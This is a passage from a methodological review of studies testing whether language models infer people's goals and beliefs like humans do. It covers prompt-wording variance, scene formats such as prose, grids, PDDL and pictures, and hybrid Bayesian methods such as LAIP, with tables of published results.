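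More reassuringly, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that paraphrasing produced no reliable shift in four models' average answers across 262 questions about which of two things they would deal with first in an emergency. However, individual answers can move while the average stays the same. If a rewording lowers the probability of bronze from 0.70 to 0.40 in one scene and raises it from 0.40 to 0.70 in another, the average is 0.55 both times.

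There is also no simple rule for writing a stable prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined whether role descriptions, sentence structure, the layout of the criteria, length, verb choice or requests for brevity predicted how well different models agreed. None predicted agreement better than a random grouping of the prompts.

### Four prompts for judging a speaker

A prompt can also include instructions on how to approach the judgement. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) compared four prompts by how closely the resulting ratings matched people's. The experiment concerns impressions of speakers rather than goals, but it used graded ratings much as the goal studies do.

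In the human experiment, 371 people read short dialogues. In one, Jamie tells an insurance agent that a stolen bicycle cost either "$500" or "about $500". In another version, Jamie talks to a friend who might buy a bicycle. People rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on six traits, including competence, helpfulness and pedantry. They thought precise speakers were more competent, especially when the situation called for precision.

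GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same speakers. Mühlenbernd ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the ratings. The prompts were:

- **Minimal:** the same instructions that people received.
- **Alternatives:** the minimal prompt plus a worked example. Sam says that a meeting starts "at around 9", and the example explains why an approximate answer can be polite and gives Sam a rating of 6.
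- **Motives:** the minimal prompt plus an instruction to list two or three reasons for the speaker's choice of words, considering what the speaker might know and want, and then give a balanced evaluation.
- **Combined:** both additions together.

All three models reproduced the direction of all ten effects in the human data, whichever prompt they received. Their rank correlations with people were between 0.83 and 0.95. The prompts mainly changed the size of the ratings and effects, which Mühlenbernd measured in two ways. The rating error is the square root of the average squared gap between the model's mean ratings and people's. The effect deviation starts from a ratio:

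effect size ratio = size of the model's effect ÷ size of the human effect

It then averages how far this ratio is from 1 across the ten effects. For example, if precise wording raises people's competence ratings by 0.5 points and a model's by 1.2, the ratio is 2.4 and the deviation is 1.4. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Model | Measure | Minimal | Alternatives | Motives | Combined |
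|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rating error | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | Effect deviation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rating error | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Effect deviation | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rating error | 1.26 | 1.42 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Effect deviation | 1.48 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

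The combined prompt improved both measures for every model. Gemini, which exaggerated the most, did better with the motives prompt alone. The alternatives prompt helped GPT-4o mini but made Claude and Gemini exaggerate the effects more.

Mühlenbernd's explanation is that thinking about a speaker's knowledge and motives moderates the inference. But the motives prompt also warns against assuming a single motive and asks for a "balanced" evaluation, which could pull ratings towards the middle without any reasoning about motives. A prompt that asked only for a balanced rating would test this simpler explanation. The motives prompt also asks for a list of reasons but ends by telling the model to give only a number, so a model that doesn't reason before its visible answer has nowhere to write the list.

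Each condition had only one wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of considering motives from the effect of that wording. The ten runs show only how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

Telling a model to consider several possible goals would probably make overconfident goal probabilities less extreme. This would improve agreement with human judgements in ambiguous scenes but could reduce it in clear ones, so researchers should check both.

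### Thinking step by step, or in someone's shoes

*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) compared the common prompt addition "Let's think step by step" with a perspective-taking instruction, "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes". "Sally" was replaced with the name of the character the question was about. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about characters' intentions in conversations. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

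| Model | No addition | Step by step | In the character's shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.0 | 72.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.9 | 46.4 | 79.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.0 | 70.7 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.1 | 26.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.2 |

The step-by-step instruction raised GPT-3.5's score by 16 points and lowered GPT-4o mini's by 34. The larger Llama model barely reacted to either addition.

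The position of the instruction also mattered. The smaller Llama model scored 26.2% when Shinoda and colleagues put the step-by-step sentence in the prompt, and 65.3% when they made the model's answer begin with it. Starting the answer with the perspective-taking sentence gave 69.2%. The exact words mattered too. In a further test covering all the types of mental state, the same model scored 29.4% when its answer began "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes" and 16.2% when its answer began "Let's put ourselves in shoes of others". A score well below guessing suggests that many answers were unusable, so some of these differences may reflect formatting more than inference.

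The results for goals are also mixed. Kim and colleagues used the text version of the household questions in MMToM-QA, with letters in place of the names of rooms and objects. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on goal questions from 39.8% to 56.1%, but left Gemini 1.5 Pro at 28.6% and Qwen 2.5 at 32.7%. Each question has two options, so Gemini's and Qwen's scores are below chance, which means that both models were making a systematic error that the instruction did not correct.

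A prompt can also improve a model's results without improving its inferences. In the employee game by Sohail and colleagues, asking models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own raised the earnings of all three models tested this way. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's predictions were right less often than chance, and DeepSeek's were no better than chance. Groups of players that switched moves more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models' play more varied.

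### What worked examples teach

Adding example scenes with people's ratings to the prompt can bring a model's ratings closer to people's, but the model may learn only how people use the scale. For instance, if the example ratings rarely go above 6, the model can lower its own ratings without getting any better at working out where Alice is going.

In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), models predicted how well reading questions separate stronger students from weaker ones. Giving GPT-5.5 four examples with human-derived values raised its overall correlation from 0.13 to 0.26 and reduced its error. Among questions of the same difficulty, however, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The examples had taught the model the typical values for each difficulty level, but not which questions within a level separate students better.

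The choice and order of examples can introduce errors. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), Llama models rated interview answers most accurately after three examples, one low-scoring, one medium-scoring and one high-scoring. Examples from only one end of the scale gave worse results. With four or more examples, the ratings drifted towards the score of the last one. A goal prompt whose last example gives bronze a 7 could therefore raise the next rating regardless of the scene.

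To find out what a model learns from examples in the prompt, we can fit a simple statistical correction to the same examples and compare the results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) put five examples of human answers in the prompt, and separately used the same five to fit a regression that adjusted the model's original answers. The regression improved the match with people more consistently than the prompt examples did. If such a correction does as well as the examples in a goal study, we have no reason to think that the examples improved the model's inference. A harder test would give the model examples with ordinary keys and then score it on scenes with a new key rule.

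### Splitting the variation

Suppose three wordings of the same question give bronze a probability of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, while repeats of any one wording typically differ by 0.03. A hundred runs of the first wording would estimate its average to within about 0.003, but the estimate would still be close to 0.70, and we would have to run the other wordings to find that the probability can fall to 0.40.

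To find out how much each source contributes, we can give several scenes to a model under the same set of wordings and run each combination several times. Each answer then has five parts:

answer = overall average + scenario + prompt + scenario-by-prompt + sampling

The scenario part is the difference between scenes, which we want to measure. The prompt part is the shift a wording causes in every scene. The scenario-by-prompt part is the extra effect of a wording on a particular scene, and the sampling part is the variation between repeats.

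Here is an invented example with three scenes. Each number is the average of ten runs, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.03.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Scene B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Scene C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Scene A averages 0.05 above the overall average, and wording 1 averages 0.10 above it. If these effects simply added up, scene A would score 0.65 with wording 1. It scores 0.70, so 0.05 is left over for the scenario-by-prompt part. Doing this for every cell, and correcting for the noise in the averages, gives these variances:

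| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.0767 | 86% |
| Prompt | 0.0092 | 10% |
| Scenario-by-prompt | 0.0024 | 3% |
| Sampling | 0.0009 | 1% |

The error in a scene's average then depends on the numbers of wordings and runs:

error variance = (prompt + scenario-by-prompt) ÷ wordings + sampling ÷ (wordings × runs per wording)

With one wording and one run, the standard deviation of the error is 0.112. Averaging a hundred runs of that wording reduces it only to 0.108, while averaging one run from each of three wordings reduces it to 0.064. When we correlate the model's probabilities with human ratings, we can leave out the prompt's overall effect, since it shifts every scene equally.

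If a scene's goal probabilities have to add up to 1, their average is the same under every wording, so the part of the variation attributed to the prompt would always be zero. Analysing one goal per scene, such as the one people rated highest, avoids this.

*Brittlebench* (2026) uses a simpler split into item, prompt and run, which also works when each item has its own set of rewordings. This split can't show whether a wording shifts the inferred goal in every scene or only in some.

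*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the full method to simulated ratings of language learners' requests, with several models as another source of variation. Repeated runs of a single prompt and model agreed almost perfectly, at about 0.93. But the estimated reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable. Five runs raised it to 0.78, and one run each of four wordings raised it to 0.84. Lowering the temperature would make the runs agree more but wouldn't remove the differences between wordings. Since Kishore chose the sizes of the effects, these numbers illustrate the method and don't show how sensitive real models are.

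*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divides the uncertainty in average scores on two benchmarks by source. When language models judged the safety of answers, the general effect of wording contributed less than 0.5% of the uncertainty, but differences in how wording affected individual judges contributed 12.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, all the prompt-related sources together contributed 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Wording is therefore not always a large problem, and a small pilot study can show whether it is one for a particular goal task.

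### Choosing the wordings in advance

Researchers should fix the set of wordings before they compare answers with human ratings. Otherwise they can try several and report the best. Suppose the correlation with human ratings has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across wordings. The best of ten wordings would then have a correlation of about 0.78 on average, even if it would do no better than the others on new data.

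Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. A few wordings are not enough to estimate the prompt variance precisely. With four, Kishore's estimate was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The paraphrases should keep the same question, rules and answer format. Messing advises treating step-by-step instructions as a separate factor, since they may change what the prompt measures.

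A paper should then report the average and range over the wordings, as well as the number of wordings, because adding wordings tends to widen the range. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports such a range for simulated participants in psychology experiments. Its score changed by up to 13.3 percentage points across three equivalent wordings, though in every case this was less than the difference between the ways of designing the simulated participants. For goal inference, it would also help to report the range for each scene, because opposite changes in different scenes can cancel out in the average.

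## Does it matter whether the scene is given as text, picture or formal code?

The form of the scene has made a large difference to some models, although few studies have changed only the form. In the clearest case, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.28 to 0.48 when a narrative replaced a plain list of moves. It fell when formal code replaced the picture.

Changing a scene's form is harder to judge than rewording it, because two forms rarely carry exactly the same information. Each form makes some facts explicit and leaves others for the model to work out.

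| Form | Makes explicit | Leaves the model to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Whatever the writer picked out, such as "past the silver trophy" | Anything the writer left out |
| List of moves | The direction and order of every step | Where each step leads and what is nearby |
| Grid of letters | Where everything is at one moment | Distances, and the order of the moves |
| Picture | The layout, with walls and colours | What each shape is, and the order of the moves |
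| Video | The order and timing of the moves | What each object is, and what closed containers hold |
| PDDL | The rules and the exact facts | The layout, from many separate facts |

Here is Alice's walk in three of these forms. In prose:

> The gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south, past the silver trophy.

As a grid, with north at the top, A for her starting point, x for where she is now and asterisks for other squares she crossed:

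```
A . G
* . .
* . .
S . .
x . .
B . .
```

And in PDDL, slightly shortened, with squares named by column and row:

```
(at alice c1r1) (at gold c3r1) (at silver c1r4) (at bronze c1r6)
(south-of c1r2 c1r1) (south-of c1r3 c1r2) ...

(:action move-south
  :parameters (?p ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?from) (south-of ?to ?from))
  :effect (and (at ?p ?to) (not (at ?p ?from))))

(move-south alice c1r1 c1r2)
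(move-south alice c1r2 c1r3)
(move-south alice c1r3 c1r4)
(move-south alice c1r4 c1r5)
```

The words "past the silver trophy" give the one fact that distinguishes bronze from silver. With the grid, a model has to read that fact off the first column. With the PDDL, it has to connect the third move, which ends on c1r4, with the separate fact that the silver trophy is there.

The three versions may also differ in what Alice can do. It is unclear from the prose whether she could have picked up the silver trophy, and adding a pick-up action to the PDDL would raise the correct probability of bronze from 0.74 to 0.89, as calculated earlier. A model that gives different answers to two versions may therefore be right both times.

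Some tests deliberately give part of the information in one form and part in another. In one of the household scenes by Jin and colleagues, Emily looks in a kitchen cabinet, closes it and walks on, and the question is whether she wants a cupcake or a wine glass. The video shows her passing a wine glass without taking it. The text lists what is inside the closed containers, including a cupcake in the microwave. A model needs both the video and the text to choose the cupcake confidently, so a low score on the text alone would not mean that it reads text badly.

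### Rating what a player believes

Ying and colleagues' maze, with keys hidden in boxes, is the best test so far of whether the format of the scene matters, though it mainly concerns beliefs. Neither the player nor the observer can see inside the boxes, so the player's route is evidence of both which gem the player wants and where they expect to find a key.

42 people watched animations of the player and wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty." Another 198 people then rated a selection of these sentences from 1 to 7. Of the raters, 94 judged what the player believed at that moment and 104 judged what the player had believed at the start. Each of the 20 scenarios had three plausible sentences and two implausible ones for each kind of belief.

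In one scenario, the player first walks away from box 3, and people thought it fairly likely that the player believed box 3 was empty. After the player finds box 2 empty and heads back towards box 3, people lowered their ratings. They lowered them less for the sentence about the player's initial belief, because the player might have been sure at first that box 3 was empty, or might just have thought box 2 was more promising.

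The researchers' hybrid model, LaBToM (language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind), uses a small Llama model to translate each sentence into a formula. Each belief word stands for a minimum probability that the player gives the claim: 0.75 for "believes", 0.20 for "might" and 0.95 for "must". A separate program computes a joint posterior over the player's goal, the contents of the boxes and the player's beliefs about them. The rating is the probability that the formula is true, adjusted so that a sentence with no evidence for or against it gets 0.5.

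For comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the same sentences, three times each at a temperature of 1. The table shows correlations with the average human ratings.

| Model and input | All | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: picture, plain moves | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o: picture, narrative | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o: picture, narrative, human-rated examples | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
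| GPT-4o: PDDL, narrative, human-rated examples | – | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro: picture, narrative, human-rated examples | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro: video, narrative, human-rated examples | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Ying and colleagues tuned LaBToM's thresholds and β to the human ratings, which makes its fit look somewhat better. But when they chose the worst thresholds within a plausible range, it still correlated with the human ratings at 0.71. A version that assumed the player already knew where the keys were reached only 0.10.

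### What the narrative gives away

A sample of the plain moves reads, "The player moves right three times, then down twice, and finally left." The narrative for the same scene adds that the square gem is behind a red door, the other gems are not locked away and no keys are visible. Its description of the last move also ends with "towards box 2 and away from box 3".

That ending tells the model which boxes the moves favour, which someone judging the player's beliefs would otherwise have to notice. The score could therefore have risen from 0.28 to 0.48 because the narrative corrected GPT-4o's misreading of the map, or because it supplied a step of the inference. Ying and colleagues always added the two kinds of help together. Describing the map and then listing the moves, without saying which boxes they favour, would separate the two effects.

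The human-rated examples reveal even more, because they are people's ratings of the other four sentences about the same scenario. If people rated "box 3 is empty" highly, they probably gave a low rating to a sentence that puts a key in box 3. Even so, the examples raised the overall correlation by only 0.04 and didn't help with initial beliefs. For sentences about initial beliefs that used words such as "likely", the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.01, though this was a small subset.

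LaBToM also has the advantage of working from an exact formal description instead of a picture. To test whether this explained its lead over GPT-4o, Ying and colleagues gave GPT-4o the scene in PDDL instead of as a picture. GPT-4o's correlations fell from 0.59 to 0.32 for current beliefs, and to 0.20 for initial ones. (The appendix gives the first figure as 0.52, but the drop is large either way.) So difficulty reading pictures can't be the main reason GPT-4o did worse than LaBToM.

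This study doesn't show that pictures are generally better than text, because it has no condition with the narrative and examples alone. The picture may have helped, or the long stretch of PDDL may have hurt performance. In the LIRAS study by Ying and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better on most mazes when a formal description was added to the picture. A formal description may help when added to a picture and hurt when it replaces one, but the two studies tested different models on different tasks.

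Some of GPT-4o's errors look like a general tendency to agree. It often gave 0.8 or more to sentences that people found quite unlikely. Ying and colleagues also had 469 sentences rated both in the scenario each was written for and in others with the same map but different moves. GPT-4o responded to what the player had done, but too weakly. For current beliefs, GPT-4o with the picture and narrative averaged 0.80 in the original scenario and 0.62 in the others, compared with 0.78 and 0.48 for LaBToM. For initial beliefs, GPT-4o averaged 0.76 and 0.68.

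Changing the form of the scene might harm goal ratings less than belief ratings. To judge a belief, an observer also has to consider what the player wants, because someone who walks away from a box may think it is empty or may have no use for the key. When the whole maze is visible, judging the goal doesn't involve this extra uncertainty. The prompt also asked the models which gems the player was likely to want, but the correlations cover only the belief sentences.

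### Do pictures themselves cause errors?

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of pictures more directly, by replacing words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures of those things in 1,516 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. All 42 models did worse, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points. The average loss was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. The loss was much smaller when the pictures showed the written words, so most of the difficulty was in recognising the objects.

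Part of the loss may come from the questions. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly as text, which favours the text version. Some pictures were also unclear. Two people asked to identify them got about one in ten wrong, and a question contained 4.6 pictures on average. But the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, lost only 4.2 points, so unclear pictures can't explain most of the larger losses.

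A model can read a picture correctly and still answer differently than it would from text. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of that text and as a mixture of the two. Among questions whose text a model could copy out correctly from the picture, the share it answered the same way in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for a small DeepSeek model to 90.7% for GPT-5 mini. A study of goals could likewise ask a model to list where everything is before it infers the goal, to separate the scenes it misread from those it read correctly but misjudged.

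*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from fairly recent models on goals shown in pictures. A simulated person on a grid with eight coloured objects wants to put two of them side by side. The picture shows the person's path so far, and each of the 300 questions, such as which object the person will pick up next, has two options.

| Model, answering from the picture | Correct |
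|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with or without reasoning | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training on this task | 95.0% |

GPT-5.2 did no better than a coin toss on the pictures. They evidently contained enough information, since a model with only 4 billion parameters reached 95.0% after Zhang and colleagues trained it on similar scenes. The large models ranked differently on household questions in text form, where GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 73.5% right and Gemini 3 Pro 60.8%. A model's score on pictures is therefore a poor guide to its score on text, although the change of form is only one possible reason for the reversal, because the text questions covered beliefs as well as goals.

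Zhang and colleagues also wrote the grid scenes out as text, with coordinates, a list of moves and a map made of characters. In one scene, the person starts at (8, 3) and moves left, down, down and left. The next object could be a yellow star at (4, 0) or a red star at (3, 3). Ignoring obstacles, the moves shorten the route to the yellow star from 7 steps to 3 and leave the red star still 5 steps away. A model can calculate this from the coordinates, but in a picture it has to see that the path bends towards the yellow star.

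Only two methods, both more elaborate, used this text, and the models never answered from it directly. GPT-5.2 scored 57.3% with each. Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.0% with one and 47.0% with the other, both below its 68.0% from pictures. Because the method and the form of the scene changed together, these figures don't separate their effects. The sample text also refers to an image that neither method was given.

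Models can also infer goals accurately from video when the goal is easy to infer. In *SoMi-ToM* (2025), people watching videos answered every goal question correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got 94.3% right. Scores this close to the maximum give little evidence of how these models would divide probability in an ambiguous scene.

### One choice, told as two stories

The story can also change completely while the scene stays in prose and keeps its logical structure. Muchovej and colleagues wrote the same choice as two different stories to test whether GPT-4o would treat them alike.

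| | Containers | Film festival |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper option | A box next to the character | A film starting in 5 minutes |
| Costlier option | A basket about 50 steps away | A film starting in 90 minutes |
| What each may hold | Apples, oranges or both | Action, romance or action-romance |

Each film lasts two hours, so the character can see only one. The character can't look into the containers and doesn't know the films' genres, but has beliefs about them. Muchovej and colleagues combined every possible set of beliefs, likes and actual contents, which gave 243 prompts per story. They read the probability of each action from GPT-4o's tokens.

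They compared GPT-4o's predictions with a set of rules for rational choice, under which the character takes the costlier option only when the cheaper one seems to hold nothing they like. The predictions matched these rules in 87% of the container prompts and 60% of the film prompts. The 87% is only slightly better than the 85% that answering "box" every time would score.

GPT-4o chose the option that takes more time or effort much more often in the film story than in the container story. Muchovej and colleagues also report that its answers matched a rule that always picks the less demanding option in 74% of container cases and 45% of film cases. If every answer named one of the two options, we can work out its errors. In the container story, GPT-4o predicted that the character would cross the room in 34 of the 36 cases where this was right, and in 29 of the other 207. In the film story, it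 predicted that the character would wait in all 36 cases where this was right, but also in 97 of the other 207.

The researchers then correlated GPT-4o's probabilities in one story with those for the matching prompts in the other. The correlation would be close to 1 for a model that treated the two stories as the same problem.

| Judgement | Correlation between stories | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
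| Action, given beliefs and desires | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs, given the action and desires | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires, given the action and beliefs | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Desires are the closest of these to goals, and they have the lowest correlation. But many of the desire prompts contain little evidence. If the character thinks that both containers hold only apples, opening the nearer one isn't evidence of which fruit they like, and crossing the room makes no sense whatever they like. By the study's rules, one of these problems affects 90 of the 162 desire prompts. When the evidence doesn't favour any answer, small differences in wording can determine the answer, which would lower the correlation. A model with stable default answers would still have had a correlation above 0.18.

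### Are the two stories really equivalent?

The stories have the same formal structure, but they differ in a way that could change a sensible answer. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box that holds both. Someone who likes action and dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance, so they might reasonably wait for a pure action film. Similarly, someone who likes both genres might wait for a film that combines them, while someone who likes both fruits but takes only one piece gains nothing from a mixed box.

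These two situations account for 36 of the 243 film prompts. Even if GPT-4o predicted waiting in all 36, that would leave 61 of its 97 disagreements with the rules unexplained. Those 61 are harder to defend, especially as 85 minutes of waiting seems a greater burden than 50 steps.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules rather than with people because, they argued, a model could have a theory of mind unlike ours. As a result, we don't know how well people's answers would correlate between the two stories. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.18 on desires would be a clear failure if people's were 0.95, but if people's were 0.50, much of the problem would come from the stories.

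### Do the inferred states explain the action?

A model can treat two stories differently and still reason consistently within each. Muchovej and colleagues checked for this consistency in two ways. The stricter was the comparison mentioned earlier, between GPT-4o's direct answers and the posteriors calculated from its action predictions with Bayes' rule. The correlations were near zero or negative for the containers and well below 1 for the films.

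The more lenient check, which doesn't rely on Bayes' rule, tests whether GPT-4o's inferences are consistent with its own predictions. Suppose GPT-4o sees a character choose the later film and infers that the character likes action. The researchers then include that desire in the prediction task. If GPT-4o predicts that the character will choose the later film, the inference counts as valid, even if a person would have inferred a different desire.

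| Inferred from the action | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 58% | 83% |
| Both together | 56% | 89% |

Each action appears in half of the prompts, so inferences unrelated to the action would pass about 50% of the time. GPT-4o was barely above 50% for desires in the container story, but far above it throughout the film story. The last row is based on only 18 prompts per story, so 56% and 89% are 10 and 16 successes.

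Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's action predictions are unrelated to its inferences. The results for desires in the container story support this, but the conclusion is too strong for the films. GPT-4o was more consistent in the story where it agreed less with the rules for rational choice, so high agreement on one story does not guarantee that a model's predictions fit its inferences.

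The study tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and no known study has repeated it on a newer model. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to perform similarly, because such models struggle to infer causes from statistical patterns. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. It infers a model's beliefs from some of its answers and uses them to predict others. These predictions carry over to a new subject better for more capable models. But a model could be consistent about its own beliefs without being consistent about a character's preferences. To repeat the container and film test on reasoning models, researchers would probably have to ask each question repeatedly and count the answers, since token probabilities are often unavailable.

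## Do the errors come from judging actions or from combining the evidence?

A model's posterior can be wrong because the true goal is missing from the list of candidates, the prior is poor, the model misjudges how likely each action is under each goal, or it combines the prior and likelihoods badly. In the container story, GPT-4o's direct answers didn't fit its own action predictions, but we can't tell from that comparison alone which fault was responsible.

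Researchers can narrow down the source of the errors by replacing one step with an exact computation and leaving the rest to the language model. If the answers improve, the model was doing that step badly. The LIRAS ablation by Ying and colleagues was a test of this kind.

### How each fault changes the answer

Suppose Bob is at a food court and wants either Japanese or Chinese food, each with probability 0.5. He can see that the Chinese restaurant is open, but the Japanese one is out of sight. He walks past the Chinese restaurant, finds the Japanese one closed and turns back.

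Someone who wants Japanese food would walk on with a probability of 0.9, say, and someone who wants Chinese food with a probability of 0.1. Once they see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, both would turn back with a probability of 0.9. The products are:

Japanese: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405

Chinese: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045

The posterior for Japanese food is 0.405 ÷ 0.450, or 0.90. Only the first move counts as evidence, because anyone would turn back from a closed restaurant. Each fault changes the answer differently:

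| What goes wrong | Posterior for Japanese food |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| The list of candidates leaves out Japanese food | 0 |
| The prior for Japanese food is 0.2 | 0.69 |
| The model overlooks the closed restaurant and gives turning back a probability of 0.1 for someone who wants Japanese food | 0.50 |
| The model averages each goal's action probabilities instead of multiplying them | 0.64 |

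Two errors can also cancel out. A model that overlooks the closed restaurant but starts with a prior of 0.9 for Japanese food reaches the correct posterior of 0.90 by accident. Correcting only its action probabilities would raise the posterior to 0.99 and make the answer worse. Researchers therefore learn more if they replace steps in combination as well as one at a time.

### LAIP: the model judges, a program combines

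Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built a hybrid called LAIP that keeps these steps apart. In NIPE, a planning program works out the action probabilities. LAIP gets them from the language model, as follows:

1. The language model proposes 20 hypotheses about a person's food preferences, for example that he likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. In the main experiment, all 20 start out equally likely.
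2. A prompt describes the room the person is in, which restaurants he can see, whether they are open and where he can go next.
3. For each hypothesis, the model reasons about what someone with those preferences would do, and gives each available action a probability.
4. A program applies Bayes' rule to the move the person actually made, and the posterior serves as the prior for the next move.

In the first experiment, the person starts where he can see only the Chinese restaurant. He walks on until he can see all three, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, this path best fits someone who likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP, using GPT-4o, gave that preference a probability of 48.4%. The probability was 11.9% with a single step-by-step prompt and 1.2% with a direct question. Ignoring the path and giving all 20 hypotheses equal probability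 would have done better than the direct question, at 5%.

Gelpí and colleagues also tried ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods that make a model reason in repeated rounds. The preference got a probability of 3.7% with ReAct and 0.3% with Reflexion. With both methods, the probability rose that the person liked Chinese food, which is what he ended up eating.

If the Japanese restaurant is open, someone who likes Japanese food best has little reason to take the same path. LAIP lowered the probability of that preference to 0.3%. When GPT-4o was asked directly, its estimate was 1.9%, slightly higher than when the restaurant was closed, so a relevant change in the scene hardly affected its answer.

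### Exact and model-computed posteriors

A second experiment separated the action judgements from the arithmetic. It used ten paths, seven language models and a fixed list of preferences. In one version of LAIP, a program computed the posterior. In another, the language model received the prior and the action probabilities and calculated the posterior itself. The table shows how the resulting probabilities correlated with those of an ideal observer.

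| Language model | Program computes the posterior | Model computes the posterior | All steps in one answer | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

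GPT-4o could both judge actions and combine the evidence. When a program combined its action probabilities, the correlation was 0.94, and GPT-4o did just as well when it combined them itself. Its direct answers were still poor, which suggests that it didn't carry out these steps unless told to. A general instruction to think step by step raised the correlation only from 0.22 to 0.26, while a prompt that spelled out LAIP's steps raised it to 0.80.

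The weaker models had trouble with both judging actions and combining the evidence. For GPT-3.5, exact arithmetic raised the correlation from about zero to 0.62, so combining the evidence was a serious problem. The remaining gap must come mostly from the model's action probabilities, since the candidate goals and the prior were the same throughout.

However, part of that gap may come from different assumptions. In the ideal observer model, each restaurant is open with a probability of 0.95 and the person moves at random 1% of the time. The published prompt for the first experiment describes restaurants only as "almost always open" and gives no error rate. A language model that assigned a higher probability to random moves would produce less confident posteriors without making an error.

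The gains from exact arithmetic are also less certain than they look in the table. Gelpí and colleagues tested the difference between the two versions of LAIP for each model and found it statistically significant only for Mixtral and Gemma 2. And a higher correlation doesn't always mean that the probabilities are much closer to the ideal observer's. For Llama 3 8B, full LAIP raised the correlation from −0.11 to 0.55 compared with the direct question, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the ideal observer fell only from 0.140 to 0.105.

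### Nobody asked people

Gelpí and colleagues collected no human ratings on the restaurant task. They infer that GPT-4o matches people because it correlated at 0.94 with the ideal observer, and a similar observer closely matched human judgements in an earlier food-truck study.

That inference is imprecise. Suppose the ideal observer's judgements correlate with people's at 0.91, the figure for desires in the 2017 food-truck study. A system whose judgements correlate with the observer's at 0.94 could then have a correlation with people's judgements anywhere from 0.71 to nearly 1.

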